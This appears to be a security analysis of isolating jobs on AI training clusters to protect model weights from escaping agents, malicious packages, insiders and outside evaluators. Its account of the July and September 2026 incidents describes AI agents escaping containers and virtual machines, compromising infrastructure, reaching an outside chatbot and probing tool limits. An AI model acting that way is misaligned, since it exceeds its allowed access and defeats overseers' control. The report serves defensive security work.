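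Most of this code runs without a person reading it first. OpenAI gives the large volume of unreviewed actions during training as one reason for its stricter controls on research, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It also says research sometimes involves larger groups of agents than customers use, such as the team of 10,000 it set to work on the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics.

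Model-written code can do damage without any hostile intent. AI Engineer (2026), in its account of a conference talk on sandboxes, gives the example of an overzealous agent that tries to get administrator rights to finish its task. Training can encourage this. OpenAI found that, over one training run, its agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. An agent that has learned to look for forgotten permissions is much more likely to find one than an ordinary bug is to hit one by accident, so a developer should plan for model-written code roughly as it would for an intruder's.

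This code rarely needs the weights. The model runs in an inference job on accelerators, and that job can send each program to a sandbox and receive the result. Editing a presentation doesn't require an accelerator, so the sandbox can be on an ordinary machine with no connection to the fabric or the checkpoint storage. This is the clearest case for job isolation on the cluster, because the boundary separates the untrusted code from the weights.

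The two sides still have to exchange data, and the programs that handle it could be vulnerable. For example, if the program that scores the model's attempts runs with the training job's permissions, an attack on it could give direct access to the checkpoint. OpenAI's August 2026 requirements call for stronger isolation of any software that could be compromised while processing a model's output.

### What OpenAI requires

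In the July 2026 escape, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, and the rules it announced in August go further than that.

OpenAI designed its network rules to confine an intruder who breaks into either a workload or a service that workloads rely on. Services matter because a server that every job can use connects all the jobs, even if the fabric rules keep them apart. OpenAI also removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable and cut back standing privileges. It applied the strictest controls to work involving its Astra models, which it thought might have critical cyberattack abilities, and to all other cyber-related work. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement whether any of these rules separate jobs over the fabric.

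In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that it moved the checkpoints of the research models involved into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all the jobs using that family of models and locked down the weights. It then found one more checkpoint from the same family, which few people were using, and shut that down on July 29. Even in an emergency, with outside investigators helping, OpenAI took almost another week to find the last checkpoint. A developer that relies on storage permissions has to know where all its checkpoints are, and this delay suggests that even a well-resourced developer may not.

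OpenAI's November 2026 report describes three layers of containment for research. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the physical machine, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI keeps testing these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

An earlier version had already failed. On September 20 an agent in a training task used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, its second pause in two months, because the improvements it had made after July proved insufficient. This single error opened a route to the internet even though the company had set out in August to ensure that no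 single compromise would. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers.

The monitoring worked better than the boundary. Software flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. A thief would need a connection of about 220 megabytes per second to remove the 2-terabyte checkpoint from the example cluster in that time. A route that can pass questions to a chatbot might be far slower, but it would still be fast enough to send out a stolen storage key.

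OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops if the system goes down. This should work well against a misbehaving agent, which can't take another step without its model. It would do much less against an intruder who has put ordinary code into an experiment, because a program that copies files can run without a model. On the example cluster, such a program could copy the checkpoint in 40 seconds, and someone would have to notice it before ordering a halt.

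OpenAI doesn't rely on isolation alone. It concluded from the July incident that sandboxes by themselves could not contain highly capable models, and it has not claimed that its new sandboxes are impossible to breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### When the boundary on a shared machine fails

Separate identities and storage permissions protect the weights only while the experiment's code stays inside its container or virtual machine. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code in one container take over the machine.

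Accelerators add to the risk because a container that uses one also needs NVIDIA's driver and the software that connects the container to the accelerator. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in this connecting software, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, that let code in a container take control of the machine. NVIDIA has fixed that flaw. The GPUBreach attack of April 2026 exploited flaws in the driver itself. More such flaws are likely, and an attacker who finds one will usually have some time to use it before the developer installs a fix.

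Containers have failed at a frontier developer too. OpenAI acknowledged that in July 2026 its agents got out of a container, took control of the machine it ran on, and spread through the connected environment. The company then required the affected research service to run each workload in a small virtual machine, and at first it blocked all outbound traffic from these machines. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker has to break through a further layer to reach the physical machine. But in October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's own testing agents had escaped from hardened virtual machines and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

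It is safest to assume that untrusted code may eventually take over the machine it runs on. Jobs that hold the weights should therefore have whole machines to themselves, which wastes little hardware when the model is large. Several untrusted experiments can share a machine, as long as no job with access to the weights ever runs there. Giving each small experiment its own machine would waste hardware, since one that needs a single accelerator would leave seven idle on a machine with eight. An escape on a shared machine exposes the other experiments there, which is bad for the researchers who own them but doesn't give the intruder a frontier model.

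Running an experiment on a separate machine does little to protect the weights if the machine's own credentials can open the checkpoint folder. Cluster machines often have credentials for the scheduler or the storage service, and an intruder who controls the machine can use them, so the machine itself must have few permissions. The developer also has to clean the machine before a more trusted job uses it, because an intruder may have left something behind. OpenAI reinstalled the machines that it knew its agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. No developer could do that after every experiment, so it is simpler to keep a permanent set of machines for untrusted work and never move them into the group that handles the weights.

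## Does it help when a third-party package is malicious?

Isolation helps less against a malicious package than against a hijacked experiment, because the package's code may start inside the job that holds the weights. Training and inference jobs import software from outside the company, and that software runs with the job's permissions. Isolating the job can't stop the package from reading the weights, but it can limit where the package sends data and which other jobs it reaches. If the package is only in jobs without access to the weights, the danger is the same as from any other compromised experiment.

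### Inside the trusted job

A package is ready-made code that a programmer downloads instead of writing. Most machine-learning programs use Python, which puts no barrier between a program and the packages it imports. If a training program imports a package to draw progress bars, that package can read anything in the program's memory and open any file the program can open, including the checkpoint.

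If the developer splits a job in two, isolation can still reduce the number of packages with access to the weights. For example, LiteLLM is a widely used package that passes requests to models from many companies. It only has to send prompts and receive answers, so it can run in a separate job on a machine without the weights. PyTorch, the library that does the arithmetic in many training programs, has to run on the machines that hold the weights. Splitting the job would therefore help against a compromised LiteLLM but not against a compromised PyTorch.

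### How one package reaches many jobs

A programmer lists the packages a program needs, and an installer downloads them, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection to which anyone can upload. The installer also downloads any packages that those packages depend on, so a job can run code from a project the programmer has never heard of. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which followed two malicious releases in March, warned that some users might have received them through other AI tools that depend on LiteLLM.

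Unless the programmer specifies a version, the installer takes the newest one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations didn't specify a version. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so a malicious release can reach hundreds of systems in its first minute. A training run that reinstalls its packages whenever it restarts after a crash could also pick up a malicious release weeks into the run.

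On a cluster, jobs often start from a shared image, which is a saved copy of all the software a job needs. Hundreds of jobs may use the same image, and if it contains a malicious package, the hostile code runs in all of them. Each job might have its own identity, machine and fabric partition, but these don't keep the code out, because it arrives with the job's own software. Isolation is therefore less useful here than when only one job is compromised.

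The developer can reduce this risk by giving the main training run its own image, with a short list of packages that stays fixed throughout the run. Experiments can use a different image with newer software. The two images will probably still share some packages, such as PyTorch, because both kinds of job need them.

### What earlier compromises went after

Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly version of PyTorch, an experimental build, could receive a malicious package called torchtriton. Users of the stable version were unaffected. PyTorch had a genuine package of that name on its own server, but the installer gave priority to PyPI, a public package index, where an attacker had uploaded a different package under the same name. According to PyTorch (2022), the malicious code ran only in programs that explicitly imported it. It collected the machine's settings,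 the keys that let a user log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, so it would have skipped the example checkpoint, which is about 20 million times that size.

In December 2024 attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to four releases of Ultralytics, a computer vision package. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reported that the releases were available for more than 12 hours. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reported that one user noticed processors running at full load, and that others found the published package didn't match the project's public source code. Code that quietly copied weights would be harder to notice than a miner.

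The first of LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026 began on 24 March, when attackers uploaded two malicious releases directly to PyPI. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI counted 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. The code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and the tokens that jobs use on Kubernetes. Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second release was enough to run the hostile code, even if no program imported the package. *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) describes the code as a tool for lateral movement within Kubernetes clusters. Boundaries between jobs could have hindered that movement.

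The second compromise came on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the malicious release was on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters, and that users downloaded it about 49,000 times. The code ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM, so a training job could have run it just because LiteLLM was in its image. The code again collected credentials. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how, on cloud machines, it also requested the machine's own credentials. Within hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. Martin reported that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

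This kind of attack has hit a frontier developer, OpenAI. On 11 May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The wider campaign also hit the official Python package of the French AI developer Mistral. At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices and stole credentials from some of the internal code repositories those employees could open, The Hacker News reported in *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found no evidence that its production systems or intellectual property were compromised. The malware got in through employees' devices, so the incident did not test boundaries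 between jobs on a cluster.

None of these accounts describes code that looked for model weights, but that is only weak reassurance. The attackers were targeting many people at once, and most people who install LiteLLM don't have a frontier model to steal. Credentials made a better target because they are small, easy to send and useful almost anywhere. Someone who wanted one company's weights could write different code and put it in the same place.

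Full job isolation does help against credential theft, however, because it gives each job short-lived keys with narrow permissions, which are of little use to a thief.

### Keeping the hostile code out

The most direct defence is to stop the package from entering the trusted job. One method is to pin every package to a fixed version and record a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. Pinning only the version gives weaker protection. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing key could have added a new file to an old release, though PyPI knew of no case of this happening. Willison noted that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

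Pinning only delays the decision about whether to trust a new release, because the developer has to update eventually. PyPI therefore also recommends waiting for a period, such as three days, before installing a new release. Other users may find any malware in that time. But the wait also delays urgent security fixes, so the developer needs a way to let those through.

Proof of origin is less dependable. Some projects attach a signed record to each release, showing which process built it. These records helped investigators in the Ultralytics case, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The second round of malicious releases had no record, which exposed the attacker's use of an old publishing key. But the first round went through the project's normal build process and had the proper records.

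The October LiteLLM release had the same advantage. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware, even though the company had added isolated environments and stronger checks after March. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the failure to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and never revoked. The key led the attacker to a token that controlled all of the company's code. The attacker then used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. The TanStack malware also came through the project's legitimate pipeline and could reportedly create valid records of origin (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*).

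The table gives estimates of what each measure would have done in the four compromises of Python packages described above. The estimates in the first column are for a user who had already pinned a clean release.

| Compromise | Pinning with checksums | Three-day wait | Proof of origin | Blocking unapproved outbound traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Keeps it out | Works only until the package is three days old | Not yet available on PyPI | Stops the upload, if the rule covers name lookups |
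| Ultralytics, 2024 | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | Catches only the second round | Cuts the miner off from its operator |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | LiteLLM had not yet adopted it | Stops the upload |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | Fails, because the signature was genuine | Stops the upload |

Pinning and waiting do very well against the attacks in the table, but those were all discovered within days. They would help much less against malicious code that went unnoticed for months. RAND estimated that leading state-backed groups would have a better than 80% chance of success with a deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, and such a group could wait months before acting.

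A developer can also let jobs install packages only from an internal mirror, a private collection that the developer maintains. This would have prevented the confusion over names in the PyTorch case. A mirror that automatically copies every new release will copy the malicious ones too, so someone has to review packages before admitting them. Reviewing every update by hand would be very slow. Socket, the security company that published Gooding's account, advertises that Anthropic automated 95% of its dependency reviews with Socket's product. That figure doesn't measure how many malicious packages the product would catch. An attacker may also be able to trick an automated reviewer. The SL5 draft warns of code containing text designed to mislead language models that check it.

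The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the strictest rule. It would allow software to run in a weight enclave only after the AI developer has tested it, signed it and put it on an approved list. It would also ban interactive coding there, so a researcher couldn't add a package mid-session. Less thoroughly reviewed experiments would run in confined environments outside the enclave. Because the rule requires the AI developer's own signature, the genuine LiteLLM signature in October would not have been enough to admit the malware.

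But the developer's signature is only as reliable as the tests it is based on, and the draft contains little guidance on testing packages. Its guidance covers counterfeit detection, the origin of components, configuration settings and physical inspection, which suit hardware much better than Python code. This is an early draft that concentrates on measures needing years of preparation, so later versions may cover package testing.

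The draft would also make accelerators refuse unsigned code. That wouldn't stop a malicious package from copying a checkpoint, because the copying can happen entirely on the machine's CPU. Keeping the package out would depend on the approved list. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which a compromised machine combines individually authorised operations to leak data. They acknowledge that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

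### Outbound rules for each job

Full job isolation, unlike fabric isolation, includes outbound rules that would stop the stolen data from leaving. Under a default-deny rule, a job can't connect to anything outside the cluster unless an administrator has approved the destination. Both versions of the LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to web addresses that imitated LiteLLM's own, and a training job would have had no reason to contact either. The rule doesn't depend on recognising the malware, so it could also work against code that had passed every review.

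Such an outbound rule would interfere little with a training job, which can read its data from internal storage and write its checkpoints there. The job could no longer download packages from PyPI when it starts, but it could use an internal mirror or an image built in advance, and engineers could review the packages before adding them to either.

Outbound rules must cover more than web traffic. The PyTorch malware sent stolen files inside encrypted name lookups, the requests computers normally use to find a website's network address. Blocking only web connections would not have stopped it. An approved destination can also be a weakness if outsiders use it. If a job may connect to a public cloud storage service, a thief could rent space there and upload the weights to it. Like fabric rules, outbound rules are safest in a switch or a DPU, where code that takes over the machine can't reach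 them.

It is less clear that each job needs its own rule. Thiergart and colleagues would cut the whole SL5 network off from the outside and limit outbound data at the edge of each weight enclave. If no job can connect to the outside, a separate rule for the training job would add little. But on an ordinary research cluster, some jobs have to download data or contact outside services, so a single rule for the whole cluster would have to permit every connection those jobs need. Separate rules let the developer block outside access for the training job while the other jobs keep theirs.

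A malicious package in a training job with no outside access can still get the weights out if the same package is also in a job that downloads datasets. The copy in the training job could pass the weights to the copy in the download job, which could then send them to any approved destination that the thief can also use. To prevent this, the developer has to stop the two jobs from exchanging data over the fabric or through a shared folder. In this case, isolating the jobs from each other protects the weights even though both jobs contain the malicious package.

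An inference job is harder to seal off because it has to send out its answers. Hostile code in the job could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. At one megabyte per second, sending out the example checkpoint would take about 23 days. An outbound rule that only limits where data can go would not prevent this, so the developer would also need to cap how much data the job can send.

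## Does it stop a malicious insider?

Full job isolation can stop most employees whose work never involves the weights from stealing them, but it is much less effective against employees who work with them. By itself, it does almost nothing to stop the people who administer the cluster. A malicious insider already has a working account and colleagues who will explain where things are, so they don't have to break in or hide code in a package.

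### Three kinds of insider

Many employees, such as product engineers and researchers who experiment only with small models, don't need the weights. Without isolation, they may still be able to get them because someone left the checkpoint folder readable, or because their jobs share machines with more sensitive ones. Full job isolation closes these routes to an employee, as it does to a hijacked experiment. But an employee can be more dangerous than hostile code, because they may have months to look for forgotten copies, learn how the storage is organised, and apply to join a team that handles the weights.

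Other employees can use the weights or request access to them because they fine-tune the best model or keep its training run going. Isolation can take away permissions they no longer need and tie the rest to particular jobs. A fine-tuning job could still copy the checkpoint, but its outbound rules would stop it from sending the copy out. The job also produces a fine-tuned model, which is a complete set of weights about as valuable as the original, so the folder where the job saves it needs the same protection as the checkpoint folder.

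Administrators can change the isolation rules themselves. A developer can limit this power by dividing the work. If one person manages storage permissions and another manages outbound connections, neither can copy the weights and send them out over the network without the other's help.

| Insider | What full job isolation takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Staff whose work doesn't involve the weights | Access through shared machines, broad accounts and readable folders | Forgotten copies, documents, conversations, and the chance to change teams |
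| Staff who can use or request the weights | Permissions they don't currently need, and most ways to send a copy out | Whatever their approved jobs can read, and the fine-tuned models they produce |
| Administrators of the cluster | Very little, unless the company divides their duties | The power to change the rules |

Fabric isolation alone would hardly trouble any of these people.

The main benefit of full job isolation against insiders may be that fewer people could steal the weights. Suppose 600 employees can run jobs under accounts that open the checkpoint folder, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. If isolation leaves only 50 people with access, including administrators, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, and the real improvement would probably be smaller, because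 a spy who wants the weights will try to become one of the 50.

### Whom Anthropic's protections leave out

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction between insiders. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company designed ASL-3, its stronger set of protections, to stop most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". The company treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope and writes that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

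Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill, which makes the word misleading. The term covers any insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It therefore includes a new employee who can request an hour on such a system, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department who can't. Because ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope, it falls short of RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. SL3 should likely stop an insider with significant access.

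Under this definition, how a developer arranges its cluster affects how many insiders it has no defence against. If half-tested experiments run on the same systems as the best model, almost every researcher has access to systems that process weights. If the developer moves the experiments to separate machines with separate identities, most of those researchers become people its protections are supposed to stop. Isolation does nothing about the researchers who still have access, but it leaves fewer of them, which makes them easier to vet and watch.

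The definition is less clear for people outside the company. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff have access to the buildings where its models run. In an online debate about an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which used nearly the same definition, a critic argued that the cloud companies' data-centre executives plainly had access to systems that process weights. If so, the exclusion, read literally, would cover hundreds of people, or at least tens, some of whom work for Anthropic's competitors. The critic thought few readers of the policy would have expected that.

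A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the term was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy was worded differently. On that reading, Anthropic claims to protect against a cloud employee who has access to a machine but isn't authorised to access the weights. The staff member believed Anthropic did protect against such employees, but didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security.

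The critic doubted that isolation would stop a malicious insider, and estimated that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights while a machine was using them. Another participant disagreed, citing Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to read a customer's data, even for maintenance. The security company NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would still need to resist such attacks.

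Both sides could be right, because a system with no administrator login may still be vulnerable to someone who opens the case and attaches equipment. The Nitro argument also covers only one company's design, and the participant assumes that any competent provider would do as well. Either way, boundaries between jobs do little to stop a malicious employee of the cloud company. The company owns the machines and switches that enforce those boundaries, so the employee is in much the same position as an administrator.

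### What known insiders have taken

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal account on Google's own cloud service, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a network card for its AI supercomputers. At the same time, Ding was founding a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

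In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

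Boundaries between jobs would not have prevented this theft, because the documents weren't inside a job. An egress limit sized for weights would not have prevented it either. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages contain about 6 megabytes of text, and the example checkpoint is over 300,000 times as large. Many outbound rules would also have allowed the destination, since an engineer at Google has good reasons to connect to Google's cloud.

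In a more recent case, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026. He had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the complaint alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Executives often discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments there, and Alfozan had no authority to attend. According to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

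These are allegations. Prosecutors claim that Alfozan had considerable support from a foreign government and was days away from leaving for Saudi Arabia. The defence says the family had booked its flights, for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged bugging (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). Alfozan has since been free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors asked a court to revoke in late November (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

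As far as public accounts show, neither case involved weights, and the ByteDance intern damaged training jobs but apparently did not copy a model. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In 2024 a model from Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer. Both developers had deliberately given the weights to outsiders, so no boundary inside their clusters could have prevented the leaks.

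### Why insiders may prefer documents

One explanation for this record is that insiders want other things more. Ding planned to build computing infrastructure, for which chip designs are more useful than a finished model. A competitor that trains its own models might also prefer a better method, which it can reuse, to a copy of a model that will be out of date within a year. If so, a developer that spends heavily on isolating jobs is protecting something insiders rarely try to steal.

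Another explanation is that weights are harder to steal, because they are large and fewer people can open them. If that is why insiders take documents, the record is a reason to keep the protections. The few public cases can't settle which explanation is right, and they leave out thieves who weren't caught and thefts that companies kept quiet. The judge in Ding's case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding was still working at Google 19 months after it began. A more careful thief might never appear in the record. Ding also began before ChatGPT came out, when a finished model was worth much less to a thief than it is now.

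The documents matter in any case, and job isolation protects them poorly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A developer can keep a weights file in one place and guard it, but insights are spread across source code, documents, chat messages, experiments and people's memories. A thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The researchers count 44 ways to steal insights and conclude that computer security alone is not enough.

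The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person sees only what their work requires and few people understand the whole. Full job isolation can help with this. If each experiment's identity can read only its own code and results, a researcher can't browse everyone else's, but can still ask colleagues about them. At the highest security levels, they also expect isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Many researchers would probably find these measures much harder to accept than separate storage permissions, and the measures could slow research.

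### Open code and closed buildings

Some developers seem to have started a long way from this. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described years of internal warnings about weak security, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly, which makes such broad access more dangerous. Alfozan allegedly used one of OpenAI's internal AI tools to identify which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

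OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the weights. If so, an insider couldn't steal the weights directly from the shared repository, but may still be able to learn from it how jobs find their checkpoints and which identities they use. It's also unclear from the accounts how many people could change any training code in the repository, which would be another way to reach the weights. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

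Developers are also paying more attention to their staff. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of these efforts. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, while Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has told investors that people keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that governments or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

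An employee hired under a false name gets a real account with the permissions their role requires, and the cluster can't distinguish them from an honest colleague. Vetting might identify such a person, and it could also help with administrators, against whom job isolation offers the least protection. But vetting can't reliably identify someone who was honest when hired and comes under pressure later, so the developer also needs to limit what any one trusted person can do alone.

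### How two-party approval works

Under two-party approval, an employee who needs the weights submits a request stating which model, for what purpose and for how long. The system grants access, preferably for a short period, only after a second person with the authority to do so checks and approves the request. Anthropic requires this for weights and other sensitive resources, and in 2024 OpenAI described a similar rule for its weight storage.

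Job isolation makes the second person's decision more useful. When jobs run under a researcher's account, approving a request means trusting everything the researcher runs until the permission expires. If each job has its own identity, the approver can read the code first, then approve a single fine-tuning job that runs that version of it on a machine that can't connect to the outside. Approval also controls who gets to run a job with access to the weights, which isolation leaves open.

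In the example with 50 trusted employees, there was about a 5% chance that at least one would turn malicious in a year. If a theft needs two of them, and each turns independently, the chance of at least two turning that year is about 0.1%. The real figure is higher because people don't turn independently. An intelligence agency that has recruited one employee can use them to identify a second, and an agency that has placed one spy in a company may well have placed another. Two friends who plan to start a rival company are also likely to leave together.

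Routine approval can remove most of the benefit of requiring a second person, even without collusion. An approver who receives 20 requests a day, nearly all of them honest, will tend to stop reading them. If approvers accept nine out of ten improper requests, a lone insider has about a 4.4% chance of getting access, which is hardly better than having no second person. If approvers instead refuse half of all improper requests, an insider who tries three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once, unless a refusal leads to an investigation. A developer can reduce these problems by choosing the approver at random and by cutting the number of requests. Isolation helps cut requests if it leaves fewer experiments that need the weights.

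It is harder to stop a thief who has a legitimate reason to request access. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model can submit a truthful request, get it correctly approved, and then copy the weights. The second person approves the access but does not see how the researcher uses it, so the developer still depends on rules for outbound traffic and on logs that someone reads.

The controls Anthropic listed in February included two-party approval, outbound limits and separation between more and less sensitive networks, yet it still did not claim to stop insiders who can request access. This suggests that even together, these measures are not enough against such insiders in practice. Anthropic may have been cautious, and it withheld some details of its approval system for safety reasons, but it also had a strong incentive to describe its security favourably.

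Many requests for the weights also come from software. A training run that crashes overnight has to reload its checkpoint without waiting for two people to approve the request, so the job's identity needs standing permission. An insider who can change the training code can use that permission without submitting a request. A developer therefore needs a second person to approve changes to any code that runs with access to the weights, as well as changes to the storage permissions, the outbound rules and the approval system itself. Otherwise an administrator could remove the second-person requirement and then act alone.

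## Can external evaluators safely share the hardware?

External evaluators can share a developer's cluster fairly safely if their code runs on separate machines from the weights and reaches the model only through an interface. But evaluators who need only an interface can usually work from their own machines. Sharing the cluster is more useful when they want to study the model's internals. That may mean running their code in the same job as the weights, where isolation between jobs can't protect the weights.

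### Forms of access

In most outside testing, the evaluator sends prompts to an interface, and an inference job on the developer's machines returns the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. It can include versions of the model without safety training and the model's written reasoning. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides how much.

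An evaluator may also fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The evaluator supplies training examples, and the developer's own software does the training, so no outside code runs near the weights. But an evaluator who also supplies a custom loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, is adding a small program that runs inside the training job. A developer can avoid this by offering a fixed choice of loss functions.

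Evaluators who inspect a model's internals look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or at its gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect a result. The developer can provide both through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. But Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct some of the weights. They also cite researchers who worked out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it gave to possible next words.

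Some evaluators run their own code on the developer's machines, either in a separate job that sends queries to the model or inside the job that holds the weights. Others have the model act in an environment they run themselves, such as a simulated company network for a hacking test. In that case, the model can stay on the developer's hardware and send commands to the evaluator's machines.

| Form of access | Does outside code run near the weights? | What isolation between jobs adds |
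|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | No | Nothing against the evaluator |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the evaluator supplies a loss function | Little, apart from outbound rules |
| Inspecting internals through an interface | No | Nothing against the evaluator |
| Evaluator's code in the job with the weights | Yes | Only outbound rules help |
| Evaluator's code in a separate job | On the same cluster, but not in the same job | A great deal |
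| Model acting in the evaluator's environment | No | Nothing, though the evaluator has to seal the environment |

Handing over the weights is much rarer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators who receive the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as its employees. They knew of no outside evaluator who had received an unprotected copy of frontier weights just to keep a test secret. After a handover, the weights can be no safer than the evaluator's own systems.

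An evaluator's best reason to use the developer's cluster is to inspect the model's internals, because activations take up so much space. Suppose a model has 100 layers and passes 16,384 numbers of two bytes each from one layer to the next. It produces about 3.3 megabytes of activations for every token, so 600,000 tokens produce about as much data as the 2-terabyte example checkpoint. An egress limit tight enough to prevent theft of the weights would also prevent the evaluator from copying this data to its own machines.

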